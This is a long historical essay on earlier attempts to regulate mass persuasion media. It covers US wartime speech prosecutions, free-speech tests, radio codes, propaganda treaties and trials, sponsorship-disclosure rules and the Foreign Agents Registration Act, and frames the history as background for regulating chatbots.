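# Lessons from past attempts to regulate mass persuasion technologies

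## What counts as mass persuasion and how law can restrain it

A mass persuasion technology is a medium or technique that lets a few senders try to change the beliefs or behaviour of very many people. The media include film, radio and television. The techniques include subliminal messages, which are words, images or sounds too brief or faint for people to notice consciously. From the First World War onwards, governments wrote rules against the misuse of these tools. The United States is the main case here because its legislators regulated broadcasting heavily while its courts protected free speech unusually closely, so the arguments on both sides are well documented. Britain and the European Union are included for comparison because they took different approaches. The old rules matter again because legislators have begun to regulate conversational AI, or chatbots, which are programs built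 on a language model that answer each user individually in ordinary language.

### The fear of a defenceless audience

Each new medium has brought the fear that people cannot resist it. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Orben (2020) traces this fear from the eighteenth-century novel through radio and television to social media. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The worry is easy to understand, since the number of radios Americans owned had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. Orben attributes much of this pattern to technological determinism, the assumption that technology drives society and that society can do little to steer technology.

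Orben's cases are mostly about children's health and habits. The political version of the fear grew out of the propaganda of the First World War, and Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, call it the "legacy of fear". People believed that clever politicians could use newspapers or radio to control the masses at will, and could even turn a democracy fascist or communist. The underlying idea, called the magic bullet theory in textbooks, is that a message affects every member of the audience in the same way and with equal force. Scholars dispute whether any researcher ever held so crude a view, but it was a popular belief, and Lowery and De Fleur think it persisted despite the evidence against it.

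Much of that evidence came from one Ohio county. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (2025), in *H επιλογή του πολίτη*, the Greek edition of *The People's Choice*, followed the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie in Erie County. They interviewed a panel of about 600 people every month from May to November, which let them watch individuals make up their minds instead of comparing different groups of people. Repeated questioning might itself have changed people's votes, but matched control groups gave much the same answers. The researchers used each person's economic status, religion, and residence in town or country to work out which party that person was predisposed to support. Then they compared voting intentions in May with those in October.

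About 53% had a choice in May and kept it, which Lazarsfeld and colleagues counted as reinforcement. Another 14% started undecided and settled on the party that their background predicted, which counted as activation. Only 8% converted, meaning that they started undecided or in line with their predisposition and ended up against it. Of the rest, 6% went from having a choice to being undecided, 3% moved back to the predicted party from the other one, and 16% were undecided on both dates.

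Both figures may overstate the campaign's effect. The 53% is an upper limit, since nobody can show that voters who kept their preference would have changed it without the campaign. Lazarsfeld and colleagues thought the 8% was too high, because a finer measure of predisposition would have reclassified many of the converts as merely activated. They also applied a stricter test to the Republicans' main argument, that no president should serve a third term. Six voters, about 2% of the Republican vote, had backed Roosevelt in 1936, still thought him a good president, had not planned in May to vote Republican, and gave the third term as their only reason for switching.

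The number was so small partly because the people most open to persuasion were paying the least attention. Lowery and De Fleur note that even in the last twelve days of the campaign, only 54% of respondents heard a political talk on the radio. Those who did follow the campaign tended to choose their own side's material. Erie County had more than twice as much Republican material as Democratic, yet about two thirds of steady partisans, Democrats included, took in more from their own party than from the other. When people described the campaign messages that had reached them, they mentioned conversations with friends and relatives more often than radio or print. Lowery and De Fleur give several reasons why conversation should work better, including that a friend can adjust an argument when it meets resistance. A chatbot can do this too, which is one reason not to assume that the 1940 result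 applies to chatbots.

An older objection comes from the sociologist Gitlin, who argued in *Media Sociology* that Lazarsfeld's school looked for short-term, measurable effects on individuals and then concluded that the media matter little to public opinion. That method misses slow effects. The study's numbers are consistent with this objection. Before the interviews began in May 1940, 21% of the county's 1936 Democrats had already left the party, and a further 8% left between May and October. A seven-month panel cannot explain what moved the earlier group. Maxwell McCombs, in the foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's book, also points out that several of the findings belong to an era before television, when most voters identified strongly with a party.

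Lazarsfeld and colleagues acknowledged the most important limit themselves, which is that the media reinforce the views of both sides only if both have access to them. They argued that if one party had monopolised the main media, European experience suggested that the opposition might have shrunk to its most convinced members, because most people need to hear that they are right and that others agree with them. The 1940 study is therefore strong evidence against the magic bullet theory but rather weak evidence that control of the media is harmless. A government can reasonably worry about who owns the transmitters without believing that audiences are helpless.

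### Six kinds of rule

Legislators have worked with a fairly small set of tools. The table sorts them by what each does to the speaker or the message.

| Kind of rule | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech crime | The state punishes people for what they say | The US Sedition Act of 1918 made "disloyal" language about the government a crime in wartime |
| Technique ban | The law forbids a way of persuading, whatever the message | Britain forbids broadcasters to use subliminal messages |
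| Ban on advertising a product | The law keeps promotion of a lawful product off a medium | US law has kept cigarette commercials off radio and television since 1971 |
| Balance duty | A medium must present contrasting views on disputed public questions | The fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcast licensing authority, imposed from 1949 to 1987 |
| Disclosure rule | The message may stay as it is, but the audience must learn who is behind it or what it is | US radio stations have had to name the sponsors of paid programmes since 1927 |
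| Limit on the government's own persuasion | The law restricts the state as a speaker | The domestic dissemination ban, which for decades stopped US officials from distributing at home what they had made for foreign audiences |

These rules differ in how much judgement they require from the people who enforce them. An official enforcing the cigarette ban only has to identify a product as a cigarette. An official enforcing a balance duty has to decide which public questions are in dispute, which views contrast, and how much airtime is enough. A prosecutor under a sedition law must persuade a jury about what the words meant and what they might cause. Much of the later trouble came from rules that left this sort of judgement to officials.

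### What free speech law permits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. It does not bind private companies, so a newspaper may be as one-sided as its owner likes. The amendment has not always covered new media. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that films were a business outside the amendment's protection, and state boards went on reviewing them before release. The Court reversed itself in 1952.

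Review of that kind is a prior restraint, in which an official inspects material and decides whether anyone may publish it. The textbook chapter *Freedom of the Press* contrasts it with punishment after publication, which the Constitution allows if the speaker has broken a valid law. American hostility to prior restraint goes back to English press licensing, under which nobody could print without approval from state or church until the system lapsed in 1695. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, from the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China, recounts that history and cites the modern standard, a "heavy presumption" that any prior restraint is unconstitutional.

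For other restrictions, the outcome depends heavily on which test a court applies. Killion (2024) explains in *Freedom of Speech* that judges usually weigh the strength of the government's interest and how closely the rule fits it. The tests differ in how strong the interest must be and how close the fit.

The hardest test for a law to pass is strict scrutiny, which courts normally apply when the law singles out speech for its subject or message. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press*. Few laws survive this test. Laws that favour one opinion over another are the least likely to survive because they pose a particular risk that the government will suppress unpopular ideas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech*. Courts have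 sometimes struck down such laws without applying the test.

Advertising gets weaker protection. In its Central Hudson decision the U.S. Supreme Court (1980) struck down a New York rule that stopped electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity, and in doing so it laid down a test with four steps, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Central Hudson Test* gives in Justice Lewis Powell's words:

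1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must be no more extensive than necessary.

A law can fail at the third step. Rhode Island banned the advertising of liquor prices to reduce drinking, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Liquormart v. Rhode Island*. The state had to show that the ban would advance its goal "to a material degree", but it had no evidence that people would drink significantly less.

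According to the Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2019), courts have sometimes applied an even milder test to laws that require speakers to disclose factual and uncontroversial information. This leniency does not extend to disputed statements, so a legislator who wants a warning label must choose its content carefully.

The law applies a separate doctrine to broadcasting, called the scarcity rationale. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and there are fewer frequencies than people who want them, so the government has to choose who may broadcast. Because it gives a few people a privilege that it denies to everyone else, it may attach conditions. The Supreme Court first explained this at length in 1943, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Scarcity Rationale* recounts, and reaffirmed it in 1969 when it upheld the fairness doctrine in the Red Lion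 case. The rationale doesn't apply to newspapers because, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *First Amendment and Radio*, any American may in theory start one, while starting a radio station requires a licence.

The economist Ronald Coase criticized this rationale in 1959, pointing out that nearly every resource is scarce and that a society can ration frequencies by price, as it rations paper, without supervising how people use them. Defenders can reply that governments licensed the airwaves, even if they could have sold them, and that the state helps each licensee shut everyone else out. That reply is reasonable when there are three television networks, but it gets weaker as the number of channels grows.

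In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but also lets states license broadcasters and restrict speech for listed purposes such as public safety, health and the rights of others. A restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. In practice, judges ask whether it is proportionate, meaning that the harm is serious enough, and the rule limited enough, to justify what speakers lose. American judges also weigh competing interests, but they first sort the speech into a category, and that choice often decides the case. European courts are freer to uphold a restriction on political speech if the state can show a good reason for it. European governments have also had less need of the scarcity argument, because the Convention explicitly allows broadcast licensing.

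### Four questions for every rule

Whether a rule was constitutional is only part of whether it worked. Plenty of lawful rules achieved nothing. Four questions will decide how each one in this history comes out:

- Can an enforcer observe a breach?
- Is the feared effect real?
- Who decides when to enforce, and can they turn that power on opponents?
- Does the rule rest on a technical fact that may change?

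A rule is enforceable if someone other than the offender can detect a breach and prove it at reasonable cost. Anyone with a television can spot a cigarette commercial, but a hidden sponsor is harder to detect because the evidence is in someone's financial accounts and the broadcast may look ordinary. If a breach leaves no trace that outsiders can find, enforcement depends on informers or luck.

A rule is overreaching if it suppresses more lawful speech than the harm can justify. This can happen because the harm is imaginary. The bans on subliminal advertising, for example, followed a market researcher's claim in 1957 to have raised sales with hidden messages, and lawmakers need to check such a claim before acting on it. It can also happen because the rule gives officials too much discretion. A government that may decide which broadcasts are unbalanced, or which remarks are disloyal, will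 be tempted to start with its critics. Even if it wins few cases, speakers who fear a penalty or the expense of defending themselves give up lawful speech in advance, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This effect is hard to measure because researchers would have to count programmes that were never made.

A rule is obsolete when the fact that justified it no longer holds. The standard example is the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Shapiro describes how new technology undercut the scarcity rationale and the Supreme Court moved towards another ground for treating broadcasters differently, namely that their programmes intrude into the home. Governments often find a new reason for an old rule in this way, and the new reason then has to justify the rule on its own.

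The labels can overlap, since a rule may be easy to enforce and still overreach. Wartime prosecutors, for example, could usually prove what a defendant had said because the words were in print.

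## Wartime speech crimes and censorship, 1914 to 1945

During the First World War, governments tried to persuade their own citizens and silence critics. In 1914 Britain issued regulations under the Defence of the Realm Act that made it an offence to spread reports likely to cause disaffection or alarm. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and a week later President Woodrow Wilson set up the Committee on Public Information, a propaganda office run by the journalist George Creel. The Committee made films and posters and supplied newspapers with copy. About 75,000 volunteers, called the Four Minute Men, gave more than 750,000 short patriotic talks in cinemas while projectionists changed reels. The Committee closed in 1919, but the distrust of government persuasion persisted and later shaped the Smith-Mundt Act, a 1948 law on propaganda for foreign audiences.

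Unlike Creel, federal prosecutors could send people to prison. The Espionage Act of June 1917 dealt mostly with spying, but one section created three wartime offences that people could commit by speaking or writing: making false statements intended to interfere with the armed forces, trying to cause "insubordination, disloyalty, mutiny, or refusal of duty" in their ranks, and obstructing recruiting. The maximum penalty was 20 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Another part of the Act let the Post Office refuse to carry anything that violated the Act.

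The Sedition Act of May 1918 went much further than the Espionage Act of 1917, punishing "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the armed forces, the flag or the military uniform. A prosecutor using this clause didn't have to connect the words to a soldier or a recruit. The House approved the final text by 292 to 1, though 26 senators had voted against the bill. Congress repealed the 1918 additions over the winter of 1920–21 and left the 1917 offences in force.

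Prosecutors brought a little over 2,000 cases under the Espionage Act of 1917 and the Sedition Act of 1918 and won about 1,000 convictions. Nearly half of the cases came from 13 of the 87 federal court districts. Radicals were more active in some of those districts, but a speaker's risk seems also to have depended on the local prosecutor.

### What the judges counted as a crime

In July 1917 the New York postmaster refused to carry *The Masses*, a socialist monthly, because of four cartoons and four pieces of writing. The publisher sued, and the case went to Learned Hand, a federal trial judge. The government argued that the magazine would make readers discontented and that discontented people are more likely to disobey. Hand thought this was probably true, but the same reasoning would cover nearly all hostile criticism of the government, and he did not believe Congress had meant to ban that.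 He read the Espionage Act as covering only words that urged people to break the law, by telling them it was their duty or in their interest to do so. *The Masses* had expressed admiration for people who resisted the draft without telling its readers to join them, so Hand ordered the postmaster to carry the issue.

An appeals court reversed him that autumn, holding that words were punishable if their natural effect was to encourage resistance and the writer intended that effect. The magazine closed soon afterwards.

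Hand's test is practical because an enforcer can apply it by reading the text, without having to predict what an audience will do. The standard objection is that a clever speaker can start a riot without asking for one, as Mark Antony does in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. The test does have this gap, but the alternative was to let wartime juries guess at the effects of unpopular opinions.

In March 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia who had sent draftees leaflets that compared conscription to slavery and urged them to assert their rights. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for a unanimous Court that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress may prevent. His example of unprotected speech was a man falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic. Holmes applied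 the test more loosely than its wording suggests. He reasoned that Schenck would not have sent the leaflets without intending some effect, that the only effect they could have on draftees was to make them obstruct the draft, and that the attempt was punishable even if it failed. A week later the Court upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, the Socialist leader, over a speech in Ohio.

By November, Holmes wanted stronger proof of danger before speech could be punished. Jacob Abrams and several other Russian immigrants had thrown leaflets from buildings in New York, calling for a general strike against sending American troops to Russia. Seven justices upheld their convictions. The defendants said they wanted to protect the Russian revolution, not help Germany, but the majority held that people must be presumed to intend the likely effects of their actions, and a munitions strike would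 have hurt the war against Germany.

Holmes dissented, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis. He denied that the defendants had the specific intent the law required, and he saw no immediate danger in what he called a "silly leaflet by an unknown man". He also argued that people who are sure of their opinions naturally want to suppress opposing ones, but confident beliefs have often turned out to be wrong, so the best test of an idea is whether it can win acceptance in open competition. He concluded that the government should step in only when speech threatens such immediate harm that there is no time to answer it.

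Fifty years after upholding the convictions of Schenck and Abrams, the Court adopted something like a combination of Hand's and Holmes's tests in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Since then, the government has been able to punish advocacy only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Under that rule, Schenck and Abrams would almost certainly have gone free.

### The prosecution of a film

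The wartime laws covered films as well as leaflets. Robert Goldstein, a Los Angeles producer, made *The Spirit of '76*, an epic about the American Revolution. The film showed British soldiers bayoneting babies, raping women and massacring American fighters, according to the New York Public Library's *United States v. "The Spirit of '76"* (2014). Such scenes might have caused little trouble in peacetime, but Britain was an ally by the time the film reached audiences.

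After Chicago's censors objected, Goldstein cut the worst scenes. He restored them when the film opened in Los Angeles in November 1917, according to The American Conservative, and federal agents seized the film and arrested him. The indictment accused him of intending to arouse "antagonism, hatred, and enmity" towards the British people.

The Espionage Act did not forbid hatred of Britain, so the government argued that viewers would come to hate an ally and that soldiers and possible recruits would then be less willing to fight beside it. Benjamin Bledsoe, the judge who ruled on the seizure, accepted this argument. "History is history, and fact is fact," he wrote, but he thought the emergency mattered more. Accuracy was therefore no defence, and the prosecution did not have to show that any viewer had refused to serve.

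*Goldstein Is Found Guilty* (Harleman, 1918) reported in the film trade press that a jury convicted Goldstein on two counts on 15 April 1918. The Sedition Act was passed a month later, so the supposedly narrower 1917 law was enough to convict him. He was sentenced to ten years in prison and fined $5,000, and Wilson later commuted the prison term to three years. His company went bankrupt. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes the sentence as a strong signal to film-makers not to portray America's allies unfavourably. The cause of this chilling effect is unusually clear. The encyclopedia adds that modern commentators consider Goldstein foolish to have restored the scenes, but not a traitor.

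Goldstein could expect little help from the First Amendment because of the Supreme Court's 1915 ruling in *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*. Ohio required a board of censors to approve every film, and a distributor argued that this violated freedom of speech. The Court replied that showing films was "a business, pure and simple", conducted for profit like other spectacles. It also thought that films had a special power to do harm because they were so attractive and drew mixed audiences, including children. The justices were interpreting Ohio's constitution, since they had not yet applied the First Amendment to the states, but lawyers took the ruling to mean that film in general was not protected as speech.

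The reasoning was weak even in 1915, because newspapers are also sold for profit. The Court accepted this point in *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952). New York had withdrawn the licence for *The Miracle*, a short Italian film by Roberto Rossellini, after Catholic protests that it was sacrilegious. The justices unanimously held that films communicate ideas and that the First Amendment protects them. They said that if films had a greater capacity for evil, that might justify some special rules, but not giving a censor a standard as vague as "sacrilegious". State censorship boards continued under tighter procedures until the last one, Maryland's, closed in 1981.

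### Teaching people to recognise propaganda

After the war people learned how much of what they had read was invented or exaggerated. British newspapers had reported in 1917 that the Germans were boiling down corpses for fat, and in 1925 the British government accepted Germany's denial. The political scientist Harold Lasswell described the methods in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927). He sorted each side's campaigns by purpose: to make people hate the enemy, keep allies friendly, win over neutral countries and demoralise the other side. Lasswell did not condemn propaganda. He did not doubt its power either, but he had only examples of messages and no measurements of their effects on audiences. His book fed the popular belief that audiences were defenceless, which Lazarsfeld's study of Ohio voters later undermined.

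Many Americans concluded that propagandists had tricked them into the First World War. Some of the resulting scepticism was healthy, but it also made people slower to believe true reports of Nazi atrocities.

One response was to train the audience and leave the speakers alone. Clyde Miller, a former newspaper reporter who taught education at Columbia University, had been a government witness in the prosecution of Debs. In 1937 he founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis with a $10,000 grant from the department store owner Edward Filene. The Columbia Journalism Review records that it had a staff of seven and worked with schools. It published a monthly bulletin and study guides, and it became known for a list of seven devices, which Propaganda Critic's *What is Propaganda Analysis?* reproduces:

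- Name-calling attaches a bad label to an idea so that people reject it without examining it.
- A glittering generality attaches a word such as "freedom" so that they accept it in the same way.
- Transfer borrows the authority of something respected, such as a flag or a church.
- A testimonial borrows the authority of a person.
- "Plain folks" is the speaker's pretence of being ordinary.
- Card stacking is the selection of only those facts that help.
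- Band wagon is the claim that everybody else has already agreed.

The list is easy to teach, and Schiffrin (2022), in *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s*, judges the Institute influential in its day. But honest speakers use most of these devices too. A doctor's endorsement of a vaccine and an actor's endorsement of a cigarette both count as testimonials, so a student who learned only the devices might end up distrusting everyone equally.

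That even-handedness became a problem once Europe was at war. Time reported that two of the Institute's directors, including the economist Paul Douglas, resigned because they disliked the direction of its analyses of war propaganda. When the United States joined the war, its government started making its own propaganda, and the Institute decided that the public would easily misunderstand neutral analysis of both sides. It suspended its work and never really resumed, though it did not formally end until 1950, according to the New York Public Library, which holds its papers. Education avoids the dangers of a speech crime because nobody goes to prison, but the Institute stopped when people most needed to examine their own government's claims. Congress had tried another approach in the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which required people working for foreign interests to identify themselves.

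### Treaties and trials

Radio crossed borders, so diplomats tried to restrain it by treaty. In September 1936, governments meeting at Geneva under the League of Nations signed the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. It obliged them to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited disorder elsewhere and to ensure that none incited war. They also had to stop statements that could harm "good international understanding" if the broadcaster knew or should have known they were incorrect. Broadcasters had to correct errors and check facts, especially in a crisis.

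The convention is better drafted than the Sedition Act because it concentrates on incitement and falsehood and contains little about opinion. Enforcement was weak because each government policed its own stations, including those that broadcast its own propaganda, and the countries that caused the most concern did not join. Baade (2018), in *Fake News and International Law*, counts 22 states that joined, among them Britain, France and India. Germany, Italy and Japan never signed. The Soviet Union signed but did not ratify before the war, and the United States declined because of its constitutional protection of speech. Baade concludes that the convention played no significant role before or during the war.

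In July 1937 a member of the British parliament asked whether Britain should ratify the treaty while countries outside it kept up their propaganda (Hansard, 1937). Britain ratified it the next month anyway. In January 1938 the BBC launched an Arabic service to compete with Italian broadcasts. The service probably did more to counter Italian propaganda than the treaty could have.

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Hans Fritzsche, a well-known German radio commentator, alongside the surviving Nazi leaders and acquitted him. Fritzsche had run the section of the propaganda ministry that gave daily instructions to 2,300 newspapers, and later headed the ministry's radio division. The judges gave several reasons for the acquittal in their judgment, which PHDN reproduces. Fritzsche had sometimes broadcast false news, for example about the sinking of the liner *Athenia*, but the navy had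 supplied that story and nobody proved that he knew it was untrue. He had made strong propagandistic statements, but the judges would not hold that he meant to incite Germans to commit atrocities. He also had not attended the conferences where the war was planned.

The Soviet judge dissented, arguing that Fritzsche had been the political director of German radio and was therefore responsible for its false and provocative broadcasts. Time reported that a German denazification court was harsher than the majority and sentenced him to nine years' hard labour. At Nuremberg the defence had argued, in a document held by Harvard Law School, that international law contained no rules on propaganda. The 1936 convention did contain some, but Germany had never signed it. The tribunal did convict and hang another propagandist, Julius Streicher, whose newspaper had called for the extermination of Jews while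 he knew it was happening. So the judges were willing to punish incitement to murder, but not propaganda as such.

The Soviet Union pressed for a broader rule in the new human rights treaties. *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards* (Aswad, 2023) describes years of argument in which Western delegates feared that governments would use a ban on war propaganda as an excuse for censorship. The ban passed by 53 votes to 21, with 9 abstentions. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law", but defines neither "propaganda" nor "war". In 1983 the UN committee that monitors the treaty narrowed the ban to propaganda that threatens or results in aggression, but by 2023 it had never decided an individual complaint focused on the ban. Seventeen of the 173 member states had recorded reservations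 or interpretations. The United States, like some others, refused to be bound where the rule conflicts with free speech.

The Soviet Union did not ratify the 1936 convention until the early 1980s, when it was complaining about Western radio stations. At the same time, it rejected the clause that would have let other states take it to court. Australia, France and Britain withdrew soon afterwards, which Baade treats as a reaction to this. But the United Nations, which keeps the list of members, records that France withdrew because the convention conflicted with a new French broadcasting law. The convention is still in force for the countries that remain.

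Article 20 got its most prominent use in 2022, when the European Union suspended the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik after the invasion of Ukraine. The EU's General Court upheld the ban, citing the article. The ban was comparatively simple to enforce because it named the outlets, so nobody had to decide whether each programme was propaganda, but that did not make it justified. Aswad reports the main objections, which are reasonable. Critics say that an independent regulator should have made the decision instead of a political body, and that the court did not look hard enough for milder measures, such as labels.

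### The voluntary code for American radio

The United States took a different approach to radio in the Second World War, asking broadcasters to censor themselves. Days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship under Byron Price, a news agency editor. Broadcasters had already drawn up a wartime code, and Price's staff built on it, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950). The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) addressed each station manager as a "voluntary censor" and carried no criminal penalties. However, stations depended on federal licences, and owners had worried about a military takeover, so their compliance may not have been entirely voluntary.

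Most of the code concerned facts an enemy could use. VCU Libraries' *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* lists weather, troop locations and movements, damage from enemy attacks, fortifications and unconfirmed rumours among the things to keep off the air. Stations could not broadcast telephone calls, because nobody could vet them in advance.

On request programmes, stations refused musical requests made by telephone or telegram and held posted requests for an unpredictable time before playing them. A spy might otherwise request a certain song at a certain hour as a signal to a submarine offshore. Stations treated lost-and-found notices similarly, since an announcement about a missing dog could also carry a message. There is little sign that enemy agents ever used these methods, so the precaution may have been unnecessary. But it inconvenienced listeners very little, and stations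 could still play the songs later.

Journalists complied well with the censorship codes. The historian Michael Sweeney, in *Secrets of Victory* (2001), found that no print journalist and only one radio journalist deliberately broke the codes after learning of them and understanding their purpose. Even Eleanor Roosevelt received a stern letter for mentioning the weather in her newspaper column.

The code worked better than the Sedition Act largely because it required less of everyone. A station manager could tell whether a script mentioned rain over Chicago without judging the writer's intent or how listeners might feel. The rule applied equally to supporters and critics of the war, and a critic could obey it without giving up any argument. The information also went out of date, so most of the secrecy could end once a convoy had arrived.

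Censorship of military facts was not free of politics, because even a narrow rule can be convenient for the people who decide which facts count as military. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942) carried the official explanation for keeping the President's travel secret, which was that the enemy would like to know where he was going. That was true, but Roosevelt also toured factories in secret for two weeks shortly before the 1942 elections, and reporters resented having to keep quiet about it.

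The code surely succeeded partly because the Second World War was more popular than the First, but that popularity did not make prosecutions for opinion succeed. In 1944 the Supreme Court overturned an Espionage Act conviction for mailing racist anti-war pamphlets, because the government had not proved that the author meant to cause insubordination. That same year the Justice Department tried some 30 far-right agitators together for conspiring to undermine the armed forces. The trial went on for months until the judge died, and the government never won a verdict.

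## Laws that make persuaders identify themselves, 1927 to 2026

Congress has kept two disclosure rules for most of a century. One covers anything a broadcaster is paid to air, and the other covers people who work for foreign governments and other foreign interests.

### Paid programmes on the air

Congress first applied this kind of law to newspapers. From 1912, publishers who used cheap second-class postage had to mark paid articles as advertisements. The Radio Act of 1927 put a similar duty on radio stations, and the Communications Act of 1934 kept it as section 317. A station that directly or indirectly accepts money, services or anything else of value for broadcasting something must announce who paid during the broadcast. The FCC (2000) has long justified the rule by saying that listeners "are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded".

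Two scandals in 1959 revealed deceptions that the rule did not cover. In November, Charles Van Doren, a popular contestant on the television quiz *Twenty-One*, admitted to a House subcommittee that a producer had given him answers in advance. Rigging a quiz was not a crime, so New York prosecutors charged Van Doren and other contestants with lying to a grand jury about it. The subcommittee then turned to payola, secret payments for playing particular records on the air. Section 317 covered payments to the station, but payola usually went to the disc jockey, and the station's owner might not know about it.

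Congress dealt with both problems in 1960. It made it a crime to rig a broadcast contest in order to deceive the public, and it required everyone between the payer and the station to report payments. The reporting works like this:

1. Anyone who pays a station employee to get something on the air must tell the station before the broadcast, and so must the employee who accepts.
2. People who make a programme and take or give such payments must tell their employer, the company they are making it for, or the station.
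3. A company that supplies the programme must pass on to the station what it knows about any payments.
4. The station must use "reasonable diligence" to learn about payments from its employees and from others it deals with directly.
5. The station must tell the audience, during the broadcast, that someone paid and who it was.

Breaking the sponsor identification rules can bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, PBS News Hour (2005) reported when the FCC warned stations about video releases made to look like news. A station needn't name a sponsor when it uses ordinary free material, such as a press release or a bus company's travel film in which a bus briefly appears, unless it also received something else of value.

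The economist Ronald Coase, who had criticised the scarcity rationale, also defended payola. He saw it as a price for airtime and thought established music companies wanted to stop it because it helped small labels compete. This is a reasonable argument against a ban, but the 1960 law still lets stations sell airplay if they disclose the payment. Few want to, presumably because listeners would think less of a song if they knew someone had paid to put it on the air.

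A harder problem is that a payer can hide behind an intermediary. In 1980, Californians Against Regulatory Excess used tobacco companies' money to run advertisements against a state ballot measure to restrict smoking. The committee's opponents wanted stations to name the companies, but a federal appeals court held in 1983 that stations could name the committee and did not have to investigate who was behind it. In 2022 the same court struck down, on similar grounds, an FCC requirement that stations look up the buyers of leased airtime in federal records of foreign agents. Section 317 only requires a station to ask the people it deals with. That keeps the burden on stations low, but it also lets a sponsor comply by using a committee whose name tells the audience little.

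### Anti-drug storylines and the White House

The best-known test of the sponsorship rule involved the government. In 1998 Congress funded an anti-drug media campaign run by the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy. When the office bought advertising time from a network, the network had to donate time of equal value. At least 51% of the donation had to be public service announcements, but the office would also count programmes whose stories showed the harm done by drugs or alcohol. Each programme it counted left the network with more advertising time to sell.

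ABC, CBS, NBC, Fox and the WB all used the scheme. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC warns networks against concealing government sponsorship* (2001) lists *ER* and *The Drew Carey Show* among the programmes involved. After the online magazine Salon revealed the scheme in January 2000, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) complained to the FCC that viewers had a right to know about it.

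The networks replied that they would have shown such stories anyway, and that they could not tell before a broadcast whether they would receive credit for it. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau rejected the first argument, reasoning that the credit was worth money and that a station must name a sponsor even if it used to air similar material for free.

The second argument succeeded. The drug office's guidelines were vague, it turned down many of the programmes networks submitted, and it never gave credit until after the first broadcast, so the Bureau concluded that nobody had paid or promised anything by the time the programmes aired. An announcement would also have misled viewers whenever the office later refused credit. But a network that had already received credit for an episode, and knew it would receive more for the repeat, had to name the office when it aired the repeat. The Bureau told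 the networks to do so in future but imposed no penalty, because the duty had perhaps not been clear to them.

This fits the statute's wording but leaves an easy way around the rule. A sponsor can influence writers without promising anything if it rewards sympathetic programmes afterwards, at its own discretion. In January 2000 the drug office had announced that it would review scripts for credit only after broadcast, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *White House issues new guidelines for reviewing TV scripts* (2000). That answered complaints about officials reading scripts in advance, but it also made viewers less likely to learn of the reward. Network officials told Congress that they had shown the office completed scripts but had never altered them to earn more credit.

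In 2002, however, the FCC ruled that the White House drug office's ordinary announcements must name the office as sponsor, rejecting an appeal from the Ad Council, a non-profit that produces public service campaigns. NORML, a party to the dispute, reported the decision in *FCC Rules White House Drug Office Must Be Identified As Sponsor* (2002).

Larger penalties came later. In 2007 four radio companies paid $12.5 million to settle payola claims, after New York's attorney general obtained emails about the payments by subpoena. In 2020 the television company Sinclair paid $48 million to settle several matters, including its failure to identify a cancer institute as the sponsor of segments that resembled news. So the FCC can enforce the rule when someone produces documents. It still uses the rule, and in February 2025 warned stations against secretly offering airplay to musicians who perform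 free at station events. The rule does not cover websites or podcasts, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, handles hidden endorsements.

### Foreign propagandists and the 1938 register

The rule on foreign agents began with an investigation of Nazi propaganda. In 1934 the House of Representatives set up a committee under John McCormack, which questioned Ivy Lee, one of America's leading public relations advisers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026), a Swiss firm controlled by the German dye industry had hired Lee's company. Lee admitted knowing that his reports went to members of the German government. The reports included advice on what those officials should say in speeches for American audiences.

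The committee recommended making such people register, and Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938. Its supporters hoped that "the spotlight of pitiless publicity" would weaken foreign propaganda without censoring it. Amendments in 1942 moved the register from the State Department to the Justice Department and required agents to label propaganda. Roosevelt had vetoed an earlier version of the amendments because it would have burdened the representatives of wartime allies, and Congress then exempted agents of countries considered vital to American defence.

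An agent is someone who acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, and does certain work for it in the United States, such as political activity, public relations, fundraising or representing it before the government. A foreign principal can be a government, a party, a company or an individual abroad. The exemptions include diplomats and some commercial, religious and academic work, but people decide for themselves whether they qualify and don't have to tell anyone.

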